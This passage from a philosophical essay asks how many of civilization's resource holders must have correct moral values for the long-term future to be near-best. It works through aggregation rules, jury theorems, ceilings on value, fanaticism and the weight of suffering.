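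Nearly everyone must also be right if the people who count as right are slightly off themselves. If they achieve only a fraction a of the best value, the share of resources they need becomes (T − ε)/(a − ε), where T is the target fraction of the best value and ε is the fraction everyone else achieves. With ε at 0.01 and a at 0.95, a near-best future requires them to have 94.7 per cent of resources. With a at 0.9 they need all of them, because they only just meet the target and cannot make up for anyone else's shortfall. Lowering a from 1 to 0.9 matters much less for a mostly-great future, where the required share rises only from 49.5 to 55.1 per cent.

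When value is added up, there is also no tipping point. Moving 1 per cent of resources from people who are morally mistaken to people who are right adds 0.0099 to the score, whether it is the first per cent or the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a similar proportionality in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They imagine someone with a billionth of all power who increases her share a hundredfold, which makes the future a hundred times as valuable by her own standards. That future would still be only a ten-millionth as good as one in which she had all the power.

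Half of all resources is a large share, and far more than the one in a million that MacAskill and Moorhouse take as the smallest minority worth considering. If people with the right moral views control one millionth of resources and there is no trade, the score is barely above ε.

### When one failure drags down the rest

Addition lets success in one place make up fully for failure in another. Economists who study public goods have a family of rules that relaxes this. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use it to combine people's contributions to a shared good, and the same formula can combine the scores of resource holders:

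V = (Σ sᵢvᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here sᵢ is a holder's share of resources, vᵢ is the fraction of the best possible value she achieves with it, and ρ controls how far one holder's success can offset another's failure. The formula is ordinary addition at ρ = 1, approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at ρ = −1. Only the lowest vᵢ counts as ρ falls without limit (the *weakest-link* rule), and only the highest counts as it rises without limit (*best shot*).

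Take a future in which holders of 99 per cent of resources score 1 and holders of the last 1 per cent score 0.01.

| Rule | Score with 99% right | Share needed for 0.5 | Share needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.99 | 49.5% | 89.9% |
| Geometric mean | 0.955 | 84.9% | 97.7% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.50 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Weakest link | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

The harmonic mean is so much harsher than addition because it averages the reciprocals of the scores and then takes the reciprocal of the result. A score of 0.01 has a reciprocal of 100, so the mistaken 1 per cent contributes about as much to the average as everybody else put together. The average is 1.99, which gives a score of 1/1.99, or about 0.5.

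A harsh rule alone doesn't make near-unanimity necessary, though. If mistaken holders score 0.6 instead of 0.01, the future is mostly-great under every rule in the table even if nobody is right, since the lowest possible score is 0.6. A near-best future then requires people who are right to hold 75 per cent of resources under addition, 79 per cent under the geometric mean and 83 per cent under the harmonic mean. Only the weakest-link rule still requires everyone to be right. So unless the target is close to perfection, near-unanimity is necessary only if the residual value is very low and the rule stops the successes from compensating for it.

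Under the harsher rules, whether one person can ruin everything depends on how badly she does. Among eight billion holders with equal shares, one person halves the harmonic mean if her score falls to about one in eight billion, the same as her share. To halve the geometric mean, her score would need more than two billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. If she scores exactly zero, both means are zero, however small her share. I wouldn't put much weight on that last result, because it's hard to believe that the difference between achieving nothing and almost nothing matters so much.

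The weakest-link rule ignores shares altogether. A mistaken holder with a billionth of the resources does as much damage as one with a tenth, so the number of people matters again, as it did in voting. (All these rules take scores between 0 and 1 and leave out active harm.)

### Dykes and O-rings

The weakest-link rule comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dyke along her own stretch of coast. A rising sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everyone is only as protected as the least careful islander. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the story and collects other economists' examples, including a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and a single eyesore that can spoil the view of a village.

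Under such a rule, people may fail to do what is best even if they all know what it is. In a textbook game that Brooks reproduces, two players can each pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both contribute but nothing otherwise. Both contributing is an equilibrium, but so is neither contributing, because a player who contributes alone loses 1. With a hundred players and the same payoffs, contributing is worthwhile only if you think there's a better than even chance that all ninety-nine others will contribute. If their choices are independent, you have to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each of them. Hirshleifer thought people would settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments haven't supported this. One advantage of the rule over addition is that nobody can skip her own part and rely on other people's.

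Brooks's main objection is that the island is a poor example of the weakest-link rule. An islander who wants more protection can build a dyke around her entire plot, including the inland side. If two people each own half of a square island, this takes her three lengths of dyke instead of two, and her neighbour's carelessness no longer affects her. The rule applies again if the two save money by building one dyke around the coast, which takes four lengths instead of five. Raising only her own stretch of that dyke would then give her no extra protection.

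This objection matters when applying the rule to a whole civilization, because the result depends on how hard it is to keep one community's failure from harming the others. If communities in different star systems can govern themselves with little effect on each other, distance may already provide that protection, and the value of the whole looks more like a sum. If they all rely on one shared institution because it is cheaper, they may be making themselves depend on its weakest member.

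Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied a related form. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at launch made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill is the fraction of the product's value expected to remain after her work. Expected output is proportional to all n skills multiplied together. Two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one, for example, because adding workers to a task doesn't make up for lower skill.

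This is the same product model used earlier for a single ruler's accuracy, except that the factors are now different people's scores. It penalizes errors much more heavily than the geometric mean, which for n people is the nth root of the product. If a hundred people each score 0.99, their geometric mean is 0.99 but their product is 0.37.

Kremer multiplies skills only within one production process, however. Firms can run any number of copies of the process, and output adds up across the copies. Suppose that one holder in a hundred scores zero and the rest are perfect. If all hundred work on a single project, the result is worth nothing. If they work on ten separate projects of ten people each, the one who scores zero ruins only one project, and the total is 0.9 of the maximum, which is still near-best.

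It also matters who works with whom. Ten people who score zero will ruin all ten projects if each joins a different one, but only one project if they all work together. Kremer shows that a competitive market tends to sort people in this way. A careful worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are careful too, so that firm pays her the most. People might sort themselves into moral communities for similar reasons, but I'm less optimistic about this. Employers can see which products fail, whereas people who choose their neighbours by moral outlook can usually see only who agrees with them.

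### What it takes for everyone to be right

If every holder has to be right, the chance of success falls quickly as the number of holders grows. If each of N holders is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that they all are is q^N. For a hundred holders who are each 99 per cent reliable, that chance is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent would require each holder's chance of being wrong to be no more than about 1 in 950. With a million holders, the limit would be about 1 in 9.5 million.

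Far fewer holders need to be right if the value each one achieves is added together. If a hundred equal holders each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and those who are wrong achieve 1 per cent of what they could have, there is about a 98 per cent chance that the future is mostly-great.

The q^N calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If they all believe whatever the same adviser tells them, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that everyone is right is q, however many people there are. Shared sources of error therefore help under a weakest-link rule. Having fewer holders also helps, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who dislikes concentrated power.

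In the best-shot case, one success is enough for everybody, as when someone makes a discovery that others can copy. Adding people then makes success more likely, not less. If N people each have an independent chance q of being right, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With ten thousand people and a one-in-a-thousand chance each, success is almost certain. It therefore helps to have many people who think differently.

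### Which moral goods could behave like this?

Much of what people value about the future seems to add up, at least roughly. A wonderful life in one galaxy is no less wonderful because someone has wasted another galaxy. A weakest-link rule, under which the worst part determines the value of the whole, requires some reason why the value of one galaxy depends on what happens in the others.

A shared law is the most obvious case in which nearly everyone might have to be right. If a law stops everyone from getting more than half the value their resources could provide, even a civilization of perfect holders scores only 0.5. But how many people have to be right about the law depends on how it is made. Under a dictator, only one person does, and under majority rule, fifty-one in a hundred do. Everyone has to be right only if each person can veto permitting the best use, and that requirement comes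 from the constitution, not from how fussy the correct view is.

Groups may have to make some choices together even when no law requires it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two groups with different values working through their lists of improvements to the world. They agree on curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but eventually they reach a point where pursuing one group's near-best future rules out the other's. The additive formula still applies if each group can pursue its own future with its own resources, but not if the whole civilization has to pursue the same one, in which case the outcome depends on who chooses.

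The second candidate is holistic value. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and the village with one eyesore is a small example. Similarly, you might think a civilization in which nobody is a slave has a special good that a single slaveholding planet would destroy. Suppose this special good is worth 30 per cent of the best feasible future, and the other 70 per cent adds up as usual. If one holder in a hundred is mistaken, the future has about 0.69 of the value of the best feasible one, which makes it mostly-great but not near-best. In general, a near-best future requires everyone to be right once more than a tenth of the value depends on there being no exceptions, and a mostly-great future requires it once roughly half does.

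Other views rank futures by how well the worst-off person fares. They take the minimum over lives, not over resource holders. A holder who leaves her galaxies empty wastes them but makes no one badly off, so she doesn't lower the score. If the view counts everyone who has ever lived, past suffering has already set the minimum very low, and most mistakes future people could make won't change it.

Even people who reject adding up value in principle may have to accept something close to it in practice. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that several kinds of non-additive view come to agree with additive ones as the number of people whose lives we can't affect grows. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by average welfare. If Z people exist anyway, with an average welfare of a, then adding n people with an average of w changes the overall average by n(w − a)/(Z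 + n). When Z is much larger than n, this is almost exactly n(w − a)/Z, which is the sum of the differences between each new person's welfare and a, divided by a number that doesn't depend on who is added.

The paper argues that real background populations are large enough to substantially change what average utilitarians should care about. I think this argument is weaker for futures that span galaxies, since the people in them could easily outnumber everyone who has lived on Earth. For those futures, the argument would hold only if vast populations that we can't affect exist elsewhere.

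### Ten questions and a vote

So far each holder has acted on her own moral views. People can also pool their judgments before they act, which can greatly change how many of them need to be right.

Suppose the correct view depends on ten yes-or-no questions, and each person has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of everyone else and of her other answers. If every holder acts on her own answers, only 0.6 per cent of them get all ten right. If value adds up and the rest achieve 1 per cent of what they could have, the future achieves less than 2 per cent of its possible value. If instead 101 people vote on each question and everyone acts on the results, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance of being right on each question and about an 81 per cent chance of being right on all ten, even though there is a 54 per cent chance that none of the voters gets all ten right.

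So a civilization can act on completely correct views that none of its members holds. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that a fussy view requires nearly everyone to be right. But everyone now succeeds or fails together. In the other 19 per cent of cases, the whole civilization acts on at least one wrong answer, and if the correct view is fussy enough, it loses almost all the value it could have achieved.

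The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, explains these numbers. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is independently right with the same probability, which is greater than one half. The chance that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For the same reason, a coin slightly biased towards heads will almost certainly give more heads than tails if you toss it often enough. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

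The outcome depends on what people vote on. If the 101 voters each name a complete set of ten answers, there are 1,024 possible sets, and on average fewer than one person will name the correct one. The most popular set will usually be wrong. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision*, compare voting on each sub-question with voting directly on the conclusion. They find that voting on each sub-question is clearly better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. That is the appropriate aim here because each of the ten answers affects what people build.

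A large enough electorate could succeed either way. Out of a million voters, about 6,050 would name the correct set, and about 4,030 would name each of the ten sets with just one mistake. This fits a theorem by List and Goodin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When there are many options, a large group will almost certainly pick the correct one, even without majority support, as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong option. So a large group could hit a fussy view's narrow target even if its voters are only slightly drawn towards it.

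All of this assumes that the voters have a correct answer to find. According to the encyclopedia's entry, this doesn't require moral realism, since the theorem needs only a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote. But the standard must be the same for everyone. If "correct" means what I would endorse on reflection, and you vote for what you would endorse on reflection, then your vote is evidence for me only to the extent that we would endorse the same things.

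The larger problem is shared bias. If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 2 per cent of the time. Even people who are usually right can be wrong together. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors won't help, because they will all see the same hair. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

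The voters don't have to talk to each other for this to happen. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers can't communicate, but they have all read the same reassuring bank balance sheets and learned the same theories, so if one of them is wrong, the others probably are too.

The ten questions show how much this can reduce a majority's accuracy. Suppose that on three quarters of moral questions, the influences people share are helpful and each person has a 70 per cent chance of being right. On the remaining quarter, the influences are misleading and the chance is 30 per cent. Each person is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is right only about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of a million does no better. If each question independently has a one in four chance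 of being one on which the influences mislead, the majority's chance of getting all ten right falls from 81 per cent to under 6 per cent.

Moral questions seem especially vulnerable to shared errors. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised on their own behalf. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest or organise. If people tend to overlook the interests of anyone who can't complain, they will all make this mistake together, and counting more votes won't reveal it. Voters may also choose an answer to signal loyalty to their group. Even the spread of liberal values may be, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, a single trend that could easily have gone another way. If so, a billion people who got their opinions from that trend provide much less evidence than a billion people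 who formed them independently.

Adding voters can't fix a shared bias, but better evidence and arguments might. If the shared influences were helpful on 95 per cent of questions instead of 75, a large majority would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten right. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore think education and deliberation may be crucial, although Condorcet's original theorem makes them look unnecessary. Deliberation gives people more influences in common, but according to the encyclopedia entry, it will probably improve their judgment more often than not, though it can also spread misleading evidence and give influence to bad opinion leaders.

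## Views on which broad decency is enough

Better evidence and better ways of pooling judgments make people more likely to get moral questions right. On an easygoing view, they could get many of those questions wrong and still produce a future close to the best feasible one.

Some views are easygoing about how people live. If a decent life is worth 95 per cent as much as the best life the same resources could support, residual value is 0.95, and a civilization of morally mistaken people achieves a near-best future as long as it uses all the resources it can reach. Other views are easygoing about how many resources people use, because they put a ceiling on value that an ordinary good civilization can nearly reach. MacAskill gives a vivid case for a low ceiling.

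### Common-sense Eutopia

Tremlett (2025) hosted *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate on whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the future if humanity survives. MacAskill asked the other participants to picture a society he called Common-sense Eutopia. A very large population lives extremely well, and people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have completed science, ended war and restored Earth to a natural paradise. But they never leave the solar system, and their civilization ends in about five billion years, when the Sun's red giant phase is over.

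Civilization could in principle reach about 10^22 stars, so on a view that is linear in resources, Common-sense Eutopia scores less than one part in 10^22. MacAskill found this score far too low on moral intuition. If it is right, a gamble with a one-in-10^22 chance of an ideal society around every star, and extinction otherwise, would be better than Common-sense Eutopia. He said this troubled him more than any other problem facing classical utilitarianism.

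Tyler John, an AI researcher with a doctorate in philosophy, asked whether MacAskill was only objecting to bets on tiny probabilities. MacAskill answered with a second gamble: a 10 per cent chance of a Common-sense Eutopia 20 times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is worth twice as much in expectation as the original society, but taking it seemed wrong to him.

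The second gamble is better evidence than the first because it involves a probability of one in ten rather than 10^-22, and people judge tiny probabilities badly. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million.

But refusing the second gamble only commits you to saying that a society 20 times the size is at most ten times as good, which doesn't require a ceiling on value. Suppose value grows as the 0.75th power of size. The larger society is then about 9.5 times as good, so you would refuse the gamble, yet Common-sense Eutopia would still score only about one part in 30 million billion. Or suppose each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of value, counting up from one person. A solar system of a trillion people would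 then have about 0.35 of the value of 10^22 such systems, too little to count as even mostly-great.

Anyone who considers Common-sense Eutopia near-best must prefer it to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of an ideal society around every star and an 11 per cent chance of extinction. MacAskill guessed that, if value has an upper limit, a solar system like the one in Common-sense Eutopia would be more than halfway to it. That guess implies turning down a much less favourable gamble, with even odds of the same two outcomes.

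Many people would turn down the coin toss, but perhaps only because they don't want to risk everyone's life. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out that a sufficiently risk-averse person can behave as if value had a limit even when it has none. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, also argues for a more moderate theory of choice. If risk aversion explains their refusal, the larger society may still be 10^22 times as good. Common-sense Eutopia would then miss nearly all the achievable value, even if it were sensible to settle for it.

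### How a ceiling changes the number who must be right

Suppose value is full once a share c of civilization's resources is well used. If the people who are right hold a share s, and everyone else achieves nothing, then

V = min(1, s/c).

With c at 0.001, a near-best future requires people who are morally right to hold only 0.09 per cent of resources, and a mostly-great future requires them to hold just over 0.05 per cent. If everyone alive today had equal resources, 0.09 per cent would be the share of about seven million people, compared with the seven billion a linear view would require.

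In practice the requirement may be lower still, because mistaken holders usually achieve something. If they achieve 1 per cent of the value they could have, they produce ten times the value needed to reach a ceiling at c = 0.001, so nobody has to be right. The table lists the requirements for a near-best future at other ceilings.

| Share of resources that fills the ceiling (c) | Share that must be right if others achieve nothing | Residual value at which nobody has to be right |
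|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 90% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.09% | 0.0009 |

The top row includes every ceiling too high for civilization to reach. Such a ceiling makes no difference, because the best feasible future is then the one that uses all resources well.

Value would more plausibly level off gradually than stop rising abruptly. If V is proportional to s/(s + 0.001), for example, a near-best future needs about 0.9 per cent of resources and a mostly-great one about 0.1 per cent. The first figure is ten times what the sharp ceiling required, but it is still tiny. The point at which value starts to level off matters most.

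If a view counts bads separately from goods, a ceiling on the value of goods protects against people who waste resources but not against people who use them to make terrible things. Some departures from linearity don't help at all. John noted that on a holistic view value can grow faster than resources, which makes such a view even more demanding than total utilitarianism about how people arrange the world.

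### Fanaticism and the case for some ceiling

One reason to believe in a ceiling comes from decision theory and doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about the solar system. The argument begins with *fanaticism*, the claim that for any guaranteed outcome and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed outcome.

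Beckstead and Thomas, who call this recklessness, show how easily a series of attractive trades can lead to it. On your deathbed you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

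There are only a few ways to avoid this. One is to refuse some swap, which means holding that no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for that slight loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. If you rank gambles by expected value, being timid is the same as believing that value has an upper limit. Another way is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

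Recklessness also leads to a paradox. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it could pay. Whatever you won, you would want to trade it for another go. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory faces a version of this problem, not only those that use expected value.

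Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out in Tremlett's symposium that the axioms of expected utility theory, extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require utility to be bounded. MacAskill agreed. A contributor to the discussion of *Why I'm a Fanatic* adds that nearly all the arguments for two central axioms in the finite case also support their infinite versions.

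The axioms don't determine where the limit is, which is a problem for easygoing views. A utility function that levels off at 10^100 happy lives satisfies the axioms. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an interstellar civilization could support about 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. Up to 10^52 lives, such a function could be almost perfectly linear, and we would be in the top row of the table.

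Mogensen similarly said that value could level off and still allow futures many orders of magnitude better than ours. MacAskill replied that people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuition, which puts it very low by cosmic standards. But someone persuaded by the axioms has a reason to believe in a ceiling and no reason to think it is low.

### Reasons for a low ceiling

John challenged MacAskill to explain what could set the ceiling at any particular level. He said that a view on which it is great to have 10^12 people, but no better to have more, would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". Another commenter, Seth Herd, asked who is worth less than the others if the value of a population isn't the sum of what is good for each person. A person added just after the ceiling is reached enjoys her life as much as anyone, but on such a view her life adds no value.

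Variety might set a ceiling on value that isn't arbitrary, because it depends on how many different good things there are. David Manheim suggested that many nearly identical lives may be worth less than the same number of very different ones, so a limited population could exhaust the value available. Another commenter raised a related idea from Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, called *interestingness*. Even people who had edited themselves never to feel bored might run out of objectively interesting things to do.

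There may be a great many kinds of good life, however. If lives can differ in 173 independent yes-or-no respects, and every combination counts as a different kind, there are about 10^52 kinds, enough for every life in Bostrom's estimate to be unique. Valuing variety puts a low ceiling on value only if most differences between lives don't matter much. If it does, it also changes what we should want from other people, because a civilization that agreed on the single best life and copied it everywhere could do worse than one whose members had many different ideas about how to live.

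Lukas Gloor, another participant, defended Common-sense Eutopia from the perspective of people who already exist. Many of them, he argued, want a good future for themselves and the people they love, and a solar system has more than enough resources for that. Gloor allowed that other considerations may count too, but didn't think they should completely outweigh this one. His view puts a ceiling on value because the number of existing people is limited and most of them have limited wants.

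A more radical position is that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, so leaving 10^22 stars empty loses nothing. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, holds a version of this. Mogensen objected with an example about four possible people. The numbers are lifetime welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
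| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

(Mogensen gave Cat 6 in outcome D, but then C and D have the same total. The argument needs D's total to be higher.)

B and C seem equally good, since each contains three people at the same welfare levels. D is better than C, because the same people exist in both and have more total welfare in D. So if B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D only adds one happy person to A, which is supposed to be no improvement. B therefore isn't better than A, even though it replaces a miserable life with two good ones.

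St Jules could avoid the problem by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on what other options are available. Mogensen doubted this would work, because outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them. His argument makes it harder to defend an easygoing view by appealing to neutrality about new people.

### What a low ceiling costs

If value has a ceiling, how much good you can do depends on how much good there already is, including in places you can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to accept that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. They also construct a case in which, on a timid view, it is not better to create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, because of what might exist in another galaxy. Wilkinson makes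 a similar objection using ancient Egypt.

This objection is serious but may not favour the other side. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examined it with a related argument of Wilkinson's and found that the general principles behind both are inconsistent with fanaticism too.

In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, everyone in Utopia lives very well, and historians report that past generations did too. An unlikely conspiracy theory says that the records are false and the past was horrible. The Utopians must choose between an action that modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true and one that benefits a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. A bounded view may favour the second action, because if the records are true, the world is already about as good as it can be, and helping everyone barely changes its value. Anyone who calls Common-sense Eutopia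 near-best has to accept that improving the lives of the people in it would likewise add little value.

St Jules raised the separate worry that non-linear views favour beings whose moral status is most certain. Average utilitarianism is an example. Suppose there are ten billion people and 10^19 insects, and you think there is a 50 per cent chance that insects can be well or badly off. Giving one person a unit of welfare raises the average by a ten-billionth of a unit if insects don't count, and by a negligible amount if they do. Giving an insect a unit raises the average by about 10^-19 of a unit if insects count, and does nothing otherwise. In expectation, the person matters about a billion times as much as the insect, compared with twice as much on a total view.

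*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives an extreme case. Ava, an average utilitarian, assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the hypothesis that only she exists, and believes that otherwise there are 10^18 beings. She can give a thousand units of welfare to each of a thousand others, which would raise the average by 10^-12, or take one unit for herself. If solipsism is true, her one unit raises the average by a whole unit. Taking it is therefore worth 10^-9 in expectation, a thousand times more than helping the others, so average utilitarianism favors the selfish choice.

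Views on which extra lives matter less and less have the same problem, and its severity depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling starts to limit value at around a billion lives and the world contains 10^22 beings, an agent as doubtful as Ava should weigh her own interests at least 10,000 times as heavily as anyone else's. If the ceiling is far above the actual population, the view avoids this egoism, but only because it then agrees with total utilitarianism, so it is no longer easygoing.

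### Averages

Average utilitarianism looks easygoing because if everyone in the solar system lives as well as possible, filling more star systems with equally good lives doesn't raise average wellbeing.

This assumes there is a limit to how well one person can live. MacAskill imagined a "Mr Utility Monster" whose wellbeing keeps growing in proportion to the resources he gets. The best feasible future would give him everything, and its value would be its value on a total view divided by the number of people who have ever lived. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the shares, so a near-best future would again require about 90 per cent of resources. Mogensen thought that extra resources would bring a fixed population smaller and smaller gains. MacAskill agreed that this is true now but doubted it would remain true if technology let people live indefinitely.

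An average utilitarian who accepts the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that extra years of life eventually stop adding value can keep her view easygoing, but only if the rest of the universe is fairly empty. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* showed that average views behave like additive ones when there are enough beings we can't affect. The same paper estimates that the whole universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we could ever reach. If nobody else existed, using half of our resources well would give 100 per cent of the value of using all of them. If similar civilizations fill the rest of the universe, with lives that are neutral on average, it would give about 50.2 per cent, so value would be almost exactly linear in the resources we use well.

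On the average view, whether most of our descendants have to be right would depend on whether aliens exist. This is a version of an older objection. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces it to McMahan in 1981 and credits Parfit with the now standard Egyptian example. The simplest way to avoid all such objections is to give up the average view and make the value of each life independent of every other life.

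### Which easygoing views survive

A low ceiling on value has problems, but they don't refute it, because rejecting it means either accepting fanaticism or changing the theory of choice. MacAskill thought views with diminishing value were "also really problematic", and he had no positive view he was excited about. Still, some easygoing views are less affected by these problems than others.

A bare ceiling on the number of good lives is the weakest of these views, since nothing explains why the ceiling is where it is and it faces every objection about distant galaxies and uncertain minds. On average utilitarianism, broad decency is enough only if individual wellbeing is limited and the universe is nearly empty. A ceiling based on variety has a rationale if only broad differences between lives count. But it still faces the objection from distance, because far-off aliens who had already lived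 every kind of good life would leave us with nothing to add.

Gloor's appeal to existing people does better on this point. What happens in another galaxy doesn't reduce the value of your getting the life you want. But a view based only on existing people gives us very little basis for judging a future made up almost entirely of people not yet born. The appeal is more convincing as part of a view of value than as the whole.

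Someone may find one of these views plausible without being certain of it. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that if she weighs views by how much value is at stake on each, the unbounded ones will tend to dominate even if she thinks them unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result for anyone who handles moral uncertainty with expected utility theory. They also mention approaches that avoid this result, so it is a reason to be careful about how to weigh views against each other, not evidence that value is unbounded.

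The linear view, which counts decent lives and sets no upper limit on value, avoids most of these objections. So does a close variant on which the best possible lives are slightly better. Distant galaxies don't affect either view, and doubtful minds count in proportion to their chance of mattering. Adherents must accept that a hundred decent lives are worth more than 94 of the best lives the same resources could support, which anyone who believes in a fat tail of extraordinary experiences will deny. They must also accept both of MacAskill's gambles and score his Eutopia at less than one part in 10^22. On either view, hardly anyone has to be right about what makes a life go best, but people who want to fill the stars with decent lives must control nearly all the resources.

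## Whether a few powerful agents in error can ruin the outcome

Suppose people with correct values control nearly all the resources. Someone with mistaken values who controls some of the rest could still do worse than waste her share, which is the worst case we have considered so far. She could use it to make something terrible, destroy what other people have built, or help pass laws that everyone has to follow.

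### Waste

When value adds up, the share of value lost equals the share of resources wasted, however few people waste them. If one agent in a thousand holds 40 per cent of everything and wastes it, the future has only 0.6 of its possible value, even if the other 999 use their resources perfectly.

Inequality changes the chance of a large loss, but not how much value we should expect to lose. If every agent has a 1 per cent chance of wasting her share, the expected score is 0.99 whether or not the shares are equal. With a thousand equal shares, the future falls short of near-best only if more than a hundred agents fail, which practically never happens if they fail independently. If one agent holds 40 per cent, the future falls short at least one time in a hundred.

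### Making bad things

Let b be the share of resources that people misuse, and suppose that misused resources produce bads that weigh λ times as much as the goods the same resources could have produced. If everyone else uses their resources perfectly, then

V = (1 − b) − λb = 1 − b(1 + λ).

In the last bracket, the 1 stands for the good the misused resources would otherwise have produced, and λ stands for the harm they caused. The table shows how much misuse it takes to rule out each kind of future.

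| Weight of bads (λ) | No longer near-best above | No longer mostly-great at | All value cancelled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure waste) | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

In a similar example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, 1 per cent of resources goes into the worst things anyone can make. The future loses only 2 percentage points of value if bads and goods weigh equally, but its value is negative if bads weigh a hundred times as much. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* considers it a major mistake that the product model leaves such futures out.

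With λ at 99, a near-best future again requires near-unanimity, since holders of 99.9 per cent of resources must avoid making terrible things. But they don't all have to be morally right, because someone who spends a galaxy on monuments to herself wastes it without adding to b. Suppose people with correct values hold 60 per cent of resources, harmless people who achieve nothing hold 39.9 per cent, and the last 0.1 per cent goes into bads. The future then scores 0.501 and barely counts as mostly-great.

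But avoiding harm may take more moral insight than this suggests, because b measures resources, not people. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that people might create digital servants with bad lives because the servants are useful. Even if no one is a villain and every holder is right about almost everything, a near-best future is out of reach at λ = 99 if each holder devotes slightly more than a thousandth of her resources to such servants.

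### How heavily could bads weigh?

Two quantities determine the weight λ. The moral quantity is how much worse suffering is than equally intense happiness is good. The practical quantity is how much suffering a unit of resources produces, compared with the most happiness it could have produced. A weight of about 100 could come from either quantity alone, or from a factor of ten in each.

Many people think suffering matters more than happiness. *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, judges that some such asymmetry is more common among academic philosophers than strict symmetry. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found in nine experiments with 5,776 participants that lay people also give suffering more weight on average. But giving suffering one and a half times the weight of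 happiness (λ = 1.5) would be enough to count as an asymmetry, and at that weight a future can still be near-best if 4 per cent of its resources are misused.

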